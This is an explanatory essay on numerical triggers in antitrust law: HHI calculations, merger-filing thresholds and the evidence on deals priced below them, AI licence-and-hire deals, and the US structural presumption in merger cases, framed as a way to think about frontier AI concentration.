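# Numerical Presumptions in Antitrust as Precommitted Triggers, and Their Use for Frontier AI Concentration

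## What a numerical trigger in competition law is

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restrains cartels, the abuse of market power, and mergers that leave a market with too little competition. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do most of the enforcement. In the European Union, the main enforcer is the European Commission. The central legal tests are stated in words rather than numbers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the principal American merger statute, prohibits a merger if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The EU's test is whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. Applying either test requires a forecast of how a market will work some years from now, and two competent economists can reach different forecasts for the same deal.

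Competition law also uses numbers alongside these phrases, and some of those numbers only inform the forecast. For example, the EU's guidelines on mergers between competitors treat low levels of market concentration as an early sign that a deal is harmless. The European Commission's *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024) explains that these levels create no presumption in either direction. An official may consider the figure and then set it aside. A trigger leaves officials less discretion because it is a rule, fixed in advance, that attaches a stated consequence to a measured quantity crossing a stated value. For instance, a deal above a certain price must wait for government review, or a platform above a certain size takes on extra duties.

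### The five parts

Every trigger has a measured quantity, such as the price of a deal or a company's share of sales, a threshold for that quantity, and a consequence for reaching it. It usually also allows exceptions, either through an exemption written into the rule or through rebuttal, which means showing evidence that the number is misleading in the case at hand. A single authority may measure the quantity and decide the outcome, but often the company measures it, an agency checks the measurement, and a court makes the final decision.

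The parts of a trigger have to be considered together. A low threshold may burden companies less than a high one if those that cross it can easily escape its consequences and those that cross the high one cannot. Changing who does the measuring can also matter as much as changing the threshold. Public debate tends to focus on the threshold because it is the most visible part.

When the consequence is a legal inference, lawyers call the rule a presumption. Under a structural presumption, an authority or court infers harm or market power from market structure (shares and concentration) before anyone has proved what the companies did or what effect it had. A rebuttable presumption stands unless the affected firm produces enough evidence against it. Most presumptions in competition law are rebuttable because, according to the Commission, a quantitative rule applied indiscriminately would catch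 harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A safe harbour, by contrast, is a range of values within which an authority says it is unlikely to object. EU law has many safe harbours, mostly for agreements between companies with small market shares.

### Markets, shares and the concentration index

An authority calculates market shares within a relevant market, which is a set of products and places. Defining that market is the hardest part of measuring a share. The relevant market might be bread sold in one town, or all baked goods sold in a country.

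Analysts usually find the boundary with the hypothetical monopolist test, a thought experiment set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, a chapter of the 2023 Merger Guidelines. The analyst imagines that one profit-seeking firm controls every product in a candidate group, and considers whether it would raise the price of at least one of them by a small but significant amount, often five percent, or worsen its terms comparably. The group qualifies as a market if the change would be profitable. If the change would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the group, the group is too narrow and the analyst widens it.

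The test doesn't produce a unique answer, and the agencies accept this. They give the example of a merger that creates a worldwide monopoly in food. It would lessen competition in food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies, and each of these is a proper relevant market. This is awkward for a trigger, because the threshold is exact but the quantity compared with it depends on how someone defined the market.

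The next choice is the unit of measurement. Revenue is common because the data are easy to get, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* also allows for units sold, productive capacity, revenue from newly won customers, and numbers of users where a service costs little or nothing. A firm's share can vary greatly with the unit chosen. If two firms sell the same number of units, one at a fifth of the other's price, each has half the market by units, but the lower-priced firm has only a sixth by revenue, even if competition from it keeps the other's prices down.

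The standard summary of market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. It ranges from near zero, for a market with a very large number of tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared), for one firm with the whole market. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share of sales, so the index rises when firms become fewer or less equal in size. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which yields an HHI of 2,600. Four equal firms would yield 2,500.

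In a market of six firms with shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 625, 400, 400, 225, 100 and 100, and the HHI is their sum, 1,850. The largest firm makes a quarter of the sales but accounts for about a third of the index. If the two smallest firms merge, one square of 400 replaces two squares of 100, and the HHI rises by 200 to 2,050. In general, when firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index gains (*a* + *b*)² and loses *a*² and *b*², so it rises by 2*ab*. If the firm with 25 percent instead bought one with 20, the HHI would rise by 1,000.

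The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* notes that a market of five equal firms has an HHI of 2,000 and a market of six has an HHI of 1,667. So the merger in the example takes a market from the equivalent of between five and six equal firms to the equivalent of slightly fewer than five.

These figures depend on how the authority defines the market. If it leaves out the largest firm's product as a poor substitute for the others, the remaining five shares become roughly 26.7, 26.7, 20, 13.3 and 13.3 percent, the HHI before the merger is about 2,180, and the merger adds about 356. If it instead includes a more distant substitute, sold by many tiny firms whose total sales equal those of the original six, every share halves, the HHI before the merger drops to a little over 460, and the merger adds 50. The American threshold is an HHI above 1,800 after the merger and a rise of more than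 100, so the same deal exceeds it in the original and narrower markets but falls far below it in the broader one. This is why merging companies often argue for a broad market, and the agencies caution that shares in an unnecessarily broad market can understate how much two firms constrain each other.

### What crossing the line sets off

Three triggers recur in what follows, and they lead to quite different consequences.

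| | US merger filing | US concentration presumption | EU gatekeeper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Value of the deal and, for some deals, size of the companies | HHI and its change, or the merged firm's share and the change in HHI | Company's turnover or market value, and users of its service |
| Consequence | Duty to report and wait | Burden of producing evidence moves to the merging firms | Designation, with standing obligations |
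| Way out | Exemptions; early end to the wait | Rebuttal evidence | Argument that the figures mislead |
| Who measures and decides | Companies measure and file; agencies review | Agencies calculate; a court decides | Company reports; the Commission designates |

A duty to report and wait is the mildest of these. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, as the FTC describes it, parties to certain large deals must notify the government and may not close until a waiting period has run or the government has ended it early. Congress committed in advance to a delay in which the agencies can examine the deal, but they remain free to let it through. The threshold also doesn't settle whether a deal is lawful. Deals too small to report are still subject to the antitrust statutes, and *Merger Investigations*, a handbook chapter on American practice, notes that the Justice Department often investigates them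 after they have closed.

*The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust* (2024), a United States note to the OECD, describes how the concentration presumption works in a lawsuit. The government first shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a properly defined market. The court then presumes harm, and the merging firms must produce evidence that the market shares misrepresent the merger's likely effects. The more extreme the government's numbers, the more evidence the firms need. If the firms succeed, the government must produce further evidence of harm. The government bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

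Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later response, so that the response doesn't depend on a fresh decision under pressure. By that standard, the presumption commits the courts to a way of handling evidence but leaves the enforcers largely free. Supreme Court precedent binds the lower courts to the presumption, but the particular HHI values come from the agencies' own guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) points out that these guidelines do not bind courts, although judges often find them persuasive. They barely bind the agencies either, which have revised the values more than once and need not sue when a merger exceeds them. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to FTC staff, Chairman Ferguson (2025) kept the 2023 edition in force for the sake of stability but allowed for later revisions.

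Designation goes furthest. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to gatekeepers, companies that run a core platform service, such as a search engine or an app store, through which businesses reach their users. A designated company has a list of obligations for as long as the designation lasts. No merger has to occur, and the Commission need not prove harm or even dominance, the usual threshold for action against a single firm in EU law. The preamble, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, extends the Act to gatekeepers that are "not necessarily dominant in competition-law terms". The European Parliament and the Council adopted the figures as part of a regulation, so they bind the Commission as well as the companies, and more tightly than guidelines bind the agencies that issue them.

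### Why fix a number, and what it costs

A legislator might prefer a number to expert judgement for three reasons. The first is speed, since a full study of a market takes months and calculating shares takes much less. The second is predictability. A company can work out where it stands before it signs anything, provided the rule doesn't change, and Ferguson's memo points out that no business can plan around guidelines that are "one election away from rescission". The third is pressure on the authorities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (2024) describes them as severely underfunded, partly because companies lobby to keep them so, and a presumption moves some of the work of proof to the companies, which hold most of the information. A case-by-case decision also gives lobbyists a person to persuade when the stakes are highest. That concern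 has some force in Washington at present. A senior Justice Department official has defended the role of political appointees in antitrust enforcement, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, and a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Companies would still lobby under a numerical rule, but much of that lobbying would shift to the time when the number is set, and to the definition of the market.

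Numerical triggers sacrifice some accuracy, because high market shares do not always mean harm and harm can occur at low ones. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2026) treats the subject as a trade-off between quick, predictable decisions and correct ones. When the appliance makers Arçelik and Whirlpool combined their European businesses, their joint share exceeded 50 percent in various markets, but the European Commission cleared the deal without conditions because customers had other suppliers. A share limit with no exceptions would have blocked it. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Presume at Your Peril* (2025) argues that presumptions without a sound basis lead to arbitrary enforcement, which would forfeit the predictability their supporters want, and discourage investment in new products. That seems right about badly chosen numbers, but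 it is less persuasive against numerical triggers in general, because open-ended judgement can be arbitrary too.

Published rules also let companies act before the rules apply to them. In the week before a more demanding merger-filing form took effect in February 2025, the FTC received filings for about 200 deals, compared with 35 to 50 in a normal week.

### The question for frontier AI

Congress designed Section 7 of the Clayton Act to stop anticompetitive tendencies in their "incipiency", before the harm has fully arrived. The attorneys general of 23 states relied on the same idea when they urged the agencies to strengthen their merger presumptions, arguing that it is better to catch concentration as it forms than to try to unwind a merger afterwards. Someone worried that a few frontier AI developers might acquire power that governments would later struggle to reverse could similarly argue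 for obligations that begin at a measured level of concentration, before that point. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that develop them.

Applying these triggers to frontier AI is not straightforward. The American filing duty and concentration presumption apply only to mergers, but an AI developer can pull ahead by building data centres and training better models without buying another company. The gatekeeper test is a closer fit because it is based on a company's existing size. Revenue, users and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) could each rank the same companies differently. The concept of a relevant market was also devised to detect power over prices and terms, which may be only part of the power that people fear from advanced AI.

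## Merger-filing thresholds and the natural experiments on them

The American duty to report a merger is the mildest of the three triggers, and it is the easiest to study because its threshold more than tripled in a single step in 2001. Congress created the duty in 1976, when the agencies often learned of a merger only after it had closed. Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* quotes Senator Philip Hart, one of the law's sponsors, complaining that officials learned of deals from the press and might miss any that the Wall Street Journal missed. Companies with a doubtful deal had good reason to close it quickly and quietly, since courts find it hard to break up a merged business. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp 2019) recounts that the government's case against El Paso Natural Gas, which had bought its only potential rival in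 one market, lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

### How the test works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino test starts with the value of the deal. *2026 HSR Threshold* (Greenfield, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures in force since 17 February 2026. A deal worth $133.9 million or less needs no filing. Above $535.5 million, the parties must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies. Between those values, they generally must file only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Each side counts its whole corporate group, up to the ultimate parent.

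Suppose a company with billions in sales pays $300 million for a start-up. Both companies must file if the start-up has $40 million of assets, but not if it has $15 million of assets and $5 million of sales. This matters most for businesses whose value lies in patents, trade secrets or know-how that never appear on a balance sheet. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, points out that the upper figure can be the effective threshold for such targets. At 2026 levels, one could be sold for up to $535.5 million without notice. But cash left over from a funding round counts as an asset, so a well-financed start-up may still have enough assets to require a filing.

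Filing costs between $35,000 and $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal, and starts a waiting period, usually 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), the agencies can then issue a "second request" for more information and documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. An agency that still objects can negotiate changes or ask a federal court to stop the deal. A company that closes a reportable deal without filing, or before the wait ends, risks a civil penalty for each day of the violation, with a maximum of $53,088 a day in 2025. A full year at that rate comes to about $19 million, which is small compared with a deal worth billions.

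A company that files and hears nothing gets no immunity from a later challenge. The agencies can also challenge deals below the filing thresholds, but they rarely do. FTC analysis suggests that only 15 to 20 percent of American deals are reportable, so in practice the agencies examine most mergers only if they happen to notice them.

The FTC adjusts the dollar thresholds every year in line with gross national product. No official has to defend the new number, and companies know the formula in advance. But national product grows with real output as well as prices, so the thresholds usually rise faster than inflation. The minimum was $90 million in 2019 and has risen by almost half since. If the sale price of a type of business only keeps up with inflation, deals for such businesses will gradually fall below the minimum and no longer require a filing, even though no one decided to exempt them.

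### The experiment of 2001

The original minimum had the opposite defect. Congress fixed it at $15 million, so inflation pushed smaller and smaller businesses above it, and companies complained that the programme cost too much and covered too many deals. Congress then raised the minimum to $50 million, effective February 2001. Deals between $15 million and $50 million immediately stopped requiring a filing, while larger deals still required one. The legal standard for judging a merger stayed the same for both groups.

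Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes the rules for one group and leaves a comparable group alone. The treated group consists of "newly exempt" deals, which would have needed a filing before 2001 but not afterwards. The control group consists of "never exempt" deals, worth $50 million or more, which needed one throughout. The sample covers more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives these yearly averages, leaving out 2001 itself:

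| Average per year | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Never exempt, 1994–2000 | Never exempt, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

The amendment directly reduced notifications, but it left the agencies with all their powers over smaller mergers. Yet investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90 percent, compared with about an eighth for larger ones. In practice, a threshold that formally governed only paperwork had determined which mergers the government examined. The figure for newly exempt deals is partly an estimate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count of investigations outside the filing system and doubled it to allow for the FTC, but the drop is far too large for that to explain.

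The effect on mergers themselves is harder to see, because the boom of the late 1990s ended just as the rule changed and both groups shrank. Wollmann therefore split each group into horizontal mergers, in which the buyer and target belong to the same industry, and other mergers. Antitrust review is mainly a threat to horizontal mergers, so if fear of review had deterred them, they should have increased relative to other mergers after 2001, but only among the newly exempt deals.

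The data match that pattern. When deals above $150 million are left out to make the two groups closer in size, the logarithm of the number of horizontal mergers rose by about 0.18 relative to that of other mergers among newly exempt deals, and fell by about 0.01 among never exempt ones. The difference, 0.19, is an increase of roughly 21 percent. Leaving out software companies instead gives about 25 percent. By Wollmann's main estimate, the amendment led to 324 additional horizontal mergers a year. The average target had sales of about $15 million, so ten years of these mergers put roughly $50 billion of sales under the control of companies in the same industry.

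Deterrence seems to explain most of this. The agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year of any size before 2001 and 9 a year afterwards. They negotiated changes to others, but it is hard to explain 324 new mergers with those numbers unless many companies had previously decided not to try. The comparison can't show which companies had been holding back. Filing fees and routine delay fall equally on horizontal and non-horizontal mergers, so removing them would not favour horizontal ones. But even a harmless merger between competitors ran a higher risk of a long and expensive investigation than a merger between companies that don't compete, so some of the 324 may have been harmless deals that the old rule discouraged.

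*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) ranks industries by their exposure to the same amendment and compares more and less exposed ones over the next two decades. It associates the change with a shift towards larger deals, deals within an industry, and deals by repeat buyers, and finds that goods-producing and service industries responded quite differently. A PYMNTS article on the same work, also titled *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026), reports that the growth in serial and same-industry buying was particularly in services. That agrees with Wollmann, whose lists of affected industries include many local services, such as pest control, veterinary clinics and funeral homes. The shift towards larger deals is less expected, because the amendment exempted only small ones from filing. The study presents its results as associations, and many other factors could have affected mergers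 over two decades.

### Whether the extra mergers did harm

An increase in mergers between small competitors does not by itself show that prices rose or products got worse. Stapp raised this objection to the conclusions others were drawing from Wollmann's paper when it appeared, while accepting that the amendment had increased merger activity. Wollmann had sorted mergers by four-digit industry codes, which are usually much wider than a relevant market. Two funeral homes a thousand miles apart, for example, share a code but do not compete. Stapp cited a review of 80 cartel indictments from the 1970s, which found that the industry code was at least a hundred times the apparent size of the affected market in 52 of them. Stapp also noted that blocked mergers were too rare for the data to show whether their number had changed, and that exempting small deals saves companies money and frees officials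 for other cases. Wollmann had already conceded in the paper that it does not weigh the harm from consolidation against the benefits of a higher threshold.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis resolves much of this by using local markets instead of industry codes and counting patients rather than deals. People with kidney failure need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic nearby. A local market may have only two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, so one can buy the other and create a monopoly for a small fraction of the filing threshold. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete for patients on quality, and a clinic without a rival can let quality slip.

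Around 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, about half of them in deals that the parties had to report. When a reportable acquisition would have raised local concentration sharply, the FTC made the buyer sell clinics in almost 90 percent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions with the same effect, even where one company ended up with the whole market. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from a base of 64 percent. Neither rate had been changing in the years before the acquisitions.

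Wollmann then modeled how patients choose clinics, how clinics choose quality and how the FTC responds to mergers, and used the model to estimate the effects of making every dialysis deal reportable. The estimated benefits, mostly the value of longer lives, are about $2.1 billion, and the additional cost to the agencies is about $10 million. The estimate omits companies' spending on preparing filings, but with around 2,000 exempt changes of ownership, that spending would have had to average about $1 million per clinic to cancel the gain. The lowest filing fee is now $35,000, and legal fees would add to it, but a short form for small deals could keep the total far below $1 million.

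Dialysis is close to the worst case for a threshold based on deal value. Its markets are tiny, its patients can't travel far or wait, and its prices can't fall to make up for poor service. Wollmann expects the benefits of wider reporting to exceed the costs in many other industries too. That may be right, but the dialysis study can't establish it.

*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, by Aggarwal and Baxamusa, studies acquisitions across the economy in which both companies were listed on a stock exchange. It compares deals just below the filing threshold with deals just above it, first within $50 million on either side and then, as a stricter test, within $10 million. It also compares deals before and after the 2001 amendment. The combined companies cut research spending, patenting and capital investment more after unreported mergers than after reported ones. Concentration in the buyers'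 markets also rose after unreported mergers.

Companies could also spend less after unreported deals because avoiding legal costs and delay makes those deals more efficient, but Aggarwal and Baxamusa's evidence from the buyers' competitors points against this explanation. A more efficient rival should hurt competitors, yet their share prices responded better to unreported mergers than to reported ones, their profits rose, and they also cut research. Share prices alone would be weak evidence, since investors may bid up a company in the hope that it will be the next takeover target, but that hope would not raise its profits. Companies also reduced investment more after small mergers that came before their first reported deal than after small mergers that followed it. This suggests that scrutiny is the reason, since one would expect this pattern if companies behave more carefully once the agencies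 know them.

There is still a case against extending the duty to many more deals, because most filings concern mergers that raise no competition concerns. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, calculates that fewer than three filings in a hundred lead to a second request, so a universal requirement would impose costs on about 97 filers for every three whose deals get a closer look. The figure is accurate but understates the benefit, because it leaves out mergers that companies never propose for fear of review. The 2001 amendment provides the clearest evidence on these deterred mergers.

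### Pricing a deal under the line

A company that wants to avoid filing can choose a smaller target or understate the price of the same one. Wollmann looked for signs of understated prices and found little. Deals did cluster at the $50 million threshold set by Congress, with 293 at exactly that price and only a handful slightly above or below, but negotiators like round numbers. The Act also forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification.

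John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found otherwise over a longer period, from 2001 to 2019, and summarise their results in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. More deals than expected were valued just below the threshold, and the cluster moved with the threshold each year. From 2005, annual indexing set the threshold at odd figures that no negotiator would choose for their own sake, so the cluster is harder to attribute to round-number pricing. They also found no such cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt whatever their price, or when they measured deals against the following year's threshold.

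Companies appear to use contract terms to keep deals below the filing threshold. Deals just under it more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the acquired business performs. An earnout's value has to be estimated on the day of the deal, and a low estimate reduces the official price. Buyers also more often kept the target's chief executive, extended insurance for its directors, and agreed to bear more of the loss if the seller's promises about the business proved untrue. These terms are valuable to the people selling, which helps explain why they accepted lower prices. The deals were also more likely to join direct competitors, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. In retail, prices of the products concerned rose markedly afterwards compared with other products.

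This kind of pricing depends on a private target, because a listed company has a public market value and its shareholders usually vote on the sale. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no clustering below the threshold among listed targets, and buyers paid higher premiums for them in unreported deals. That makes it difficult to attribute the harm they found to companies skilled enough to manipulate a price, and deals that fell below the threshold by chance had similar effects.

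Companies can also try to avoid scrutiny by keeping exempt mergers quiet. The parties to a reportable merger gain nothing by concealing its price from the agencies, which already have the details, but publicity about an exempt merger may attract an investigator. In *Strategic announcements*, Wollmann examined some 123,000 American mergers and found that about 60 percent had no published price. Between the 2001 amendment and 2011, deals without a published price increased by nearly half relative to deals with one. Wollmann could infer some of the missing prices from the buyers' annual accounts. Most were between about $10 million and $100 million, a range in which the original rule would usually have required a filing and the current one does not. The 2019 study had left out every deal without a published price. Including them raises the estimate of sales affected by exempt horizontal mergers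 after the amendment from $273 billion to $658 billion.

### Hiring the team and licensing the model

These methods reduce the number that the test measures, but several large AI deals have avoided the measurement altogether. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI developer Inflection, along with most of its staff. It also agreed to pay Inflection a reported $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to use its models. Inflection continued in a different business. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire, or a licence-and-hire deal. Had Microsoft bought Inflection's shares for the same sum, the price would have exceeded even the 2026 figure above which the parties' sizes no longer matter. But the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies to acquisitions of shares, other ownership interests and assets. It does not cover hiring, and the agencies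 have not treated a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license others, as a purchase of assets. A deal made up only of these elements has a value of zero under the test, so lowering the threshold would not make it reportable.

The FTC opened an inquiry into the deal in 2024, after Microsoft had completed it. European authorities differed on whether they had jurisdiction, but none blocked the deal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when two "enterprises" come under common control, and in September 2024 it decided that Inflection's former team, with its know-how and the licence, amounted to an enterprise. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded the arrangement as a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too small for EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to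 take the case anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that national authorities can't refer a merger they have no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority also concluded that the deal was a merger, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German law to apply.

The British approach shows that a legal definition can reach hires and licences if it describes the business that moves rather than the form of the contract. It also leaves companies less certain which deals are covered, because they can't calculate whether a group of engineers is an enterprise. The EU and German outcomes arose because thresholds there depend largely on turnover, and a young AI developer may have very little turnover while being an important future competitor.

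Microsoft's deal became a model for others. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in 2024, and Google hired those of Character.AI the same year and the leaders of the coding company Windsurf in 2025. Each deal included a licence to the company's technology. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the FTC's top antitrust official was saying such deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules. That may overstate it, because a buyer that wants only the researchers has other reasons not to take on a company's debts, customers and lawsuits. Whatever the motive, the agencies get no notice and no waiting period, and the staff have moved by the time they investigate.

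Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers raise a related problem, since a company can gain influence over a competitor without buying it. A January 2025 staff report (FTC 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained ownership stakes or rights to a share of revenue, some consultation and control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's computing services. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch providers and could give the investor access to sensitive information, but the FTC brought no charges with the report.

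The CMA looked at the same three partnerships and at Microsoft's smaller one with the French developer Mistral, and by March 2025 had concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were both below the numerical thresholds. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had also concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

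The form of an investment can also delay an American filing. Amazon made its first $4 billion investment in Anthropic through notes that convert into shares. The Act generally requires a filing for such notes only when the holder converts them into voting shares, which may be years after the commercial relationship began.

### The vacated form and the attempt to widen the definition

In 2024 the FTC expanded the form for companies that do have to report their mergers, partly on the basis of Wollmann's research, and business groups sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the new form down on 12 February 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The new form had raised the average time needed to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 105. The Act allows the FTC to demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for reviewing a merger, and the judge took this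 to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FTC had not named any illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new one would have prevented. About 92 percent of reported deals lead to no investigation, so most companies would have paid to prepare information that nobody needed.

The dialysis study gives the judge some support. Every merger in it was either reported on the old form or not reported at all, and the FTC acted against nearly all of the worst ones reported to it. This is an argument for requiring more filings rather than longer ones, at least in an industry where clinics' locations show which ones compete. The argument is less persuasive for software or AI, where outsiders have more trouble spotting overlaps between products.

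The ruling did not affect the thresholds. Congress wrote them into the statute, along with the formula for adjusting them, so the FTC cannot be accused of exceeding its powers by applying them. The FTC wrote the form itself under a general grant of authority, and the form lasted a year. An agency that wants a trigger to survive a change of government or a hostile lawsuit has reason to prefer one set by statute, although a bad number is then harder to correct.

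An appeals court refused in March 2026 to suspend the ruling, so the old form returned. Within days the two agencies issued the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which covers both the form and which deals must be reported. It describes a rise in unreported transactions that "have the practical effect of eliminating a market participant", and names acquihires, reverse acquihires, non-exclusive licences and convertible securities. It also seeks comment on whether the current rules adequately capture licences and hires. Any resulting change would alter what the trigger measures but leave the dollar figures as they are.

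In 2013 the FTC adopted a rule that treats certain exclusive patent licences in the drug industry as asset purchases, which can require a merger filing. A federal appeals court upheld the rule two years later. Covering non-exclusive licences would go further. Software companies grant them constantly, so a rule that caught all of them would overwhelm the agencies with filings. A workable rule would probably have to combine several facts, such as a licence, a large payment and the departure of most of a company's technical staff to the same buyer within a few months. It would then have to define "most" as a percentage, and companies could keep their deals below that percentage, as they do with the price threshold.

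The request drew more than 50 comments. The attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia asked for more disclosure about acquihires, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). On 26 May the appeals court paused the FTC's appeal until the end of the year so that the agency could decide what to propose, and the FTC said it aimed to publish any proposal by then. Because a proposal must go through public comment before taking effect, DLA Piper expects the old rules to govern filings into 2027 (*Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now*, 2026).

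## The US concentration presumption in guidelines and court decisions

The Justice Department and the FTC usually start with market concentration when deciding whether to challenge a merger, and courts usually do the same when deciding whether to stop one. Guideline 1 of the agencies' joint 2023 Merger Guidelines gives the figures at which the agencies presume that a merger breaks the law.

### The two tests

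Under the guideline, the agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30 percent.

Each test requires both a high level and a minimum change, so that a trivial merger isn't presumed harmful because the market was already concentrated. The change requirement protects small buyers much more than large ones. The HHI rises by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a firm with 10 percent of the market exceeds the limit on the change only if it buys a rival with more than 5 percent, while a firm with 50 percent exceeds it by buying a rival with more than 1 percent.

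In the six-firm market described earlier, with shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent, a merger of the two smallest firms raises the HHI from 1,850 to 2,050. The agencies would presume it unlawful under the first test, even though the merged firm would have 20 percent of the market, less than the leader. Under the guidelines in force from 2010 to 2023, the presumption required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. This merger meets neither condition, since the HHI would be 2,050 and the rise exactly 200.

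| Shares of the merging firms | Merged share | HHI after the merger | Change | Presumption under 2023 values | Presumption under 2010 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 20% | 2,050 | 200 | Yes | No |
| 20% and 15% | 35% | 2,450 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 25% and 15% | 40% | 2,600 | 750 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% and 20% | 45% | 2,850 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 values create a presumption against all 15 possible mergers between two of the six firms, because the market's HHI is already above 1,800 and every merger would add at least 200. The 2010 values create a presumption against only four. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, in a market of equal-sized firms, the presumption now applies to a merger that reduces seven firms to six. Under the 2010 values, it applied to a reduction from five to four but not from six to five.

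The share test matters mainly where one large firm faces many tiny ones. Suppose a firm with 28 percent of sales buys a rival with 3 percent, and every other firm has less than half a percent. The HHI after the merger is below 1,000, too low for the first test. But the merged firm has 31 percent of sales and the HHI has risen by 168, so the agencies presume the merger unlawful.

The agencies may also count significant competitors instead of calculating the HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice considers this most useful when a wide gap separates the main firms from the rest, or when shares are hard to measure. Counting competitors makes the rule less mechanical, since someone has to decide which ones are significant.

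### How the courts built the presumption

The Supreme Court created the presumption in 1963, in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. The combined bank would have had at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the city and its surrounding counties, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44 percent to 59 percent. The Court held that a merger that creates a firm with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration is "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that a court must block it, unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to do so.

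The justices wanted to spare judges from weighing masses of economic evidence and to make the law more predictable for companies. But the Court declined to specify the smallest share that would threaten undue concentration, and said only that 30 percent was enough. The 2023 guidelines therefore set their minimum at 30 percent, a figure the Court had used as an example.

Eleven years later, in *United States v. General Dynamics*, the Court allowed a merger of coal producers that the government had challenged on the basis of their past output. Power companies bought most of their coal under long-term contracts, and one of the merging producers had already committed nearly all its reserves. It had little coal left to offer for new contracts, so its past sales overstated its future importance. Since then, companies have been able to argue that even accurate shares in a properly defined market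 are a poor guide to future competition.

The modern three-step procedure, in which the burden of producing evidence passes from the government to the companies and back, comes from *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The merging companies made drilling rigs for underground mines, and they rebutted the presumption even though the deal would have raised the HHI by more than 1,400, to about 4,300. Customers in the US bought only a few dozen of these rigs a year, so a single order could greatly change a company's market share. They were also sophisticated firms that compared bids carefully. The government argued that the companies had to show clearly that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. The court rejected that requirement because it would in practice have shifted the burden of persuasion to the companies, and the merger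 went ahead.

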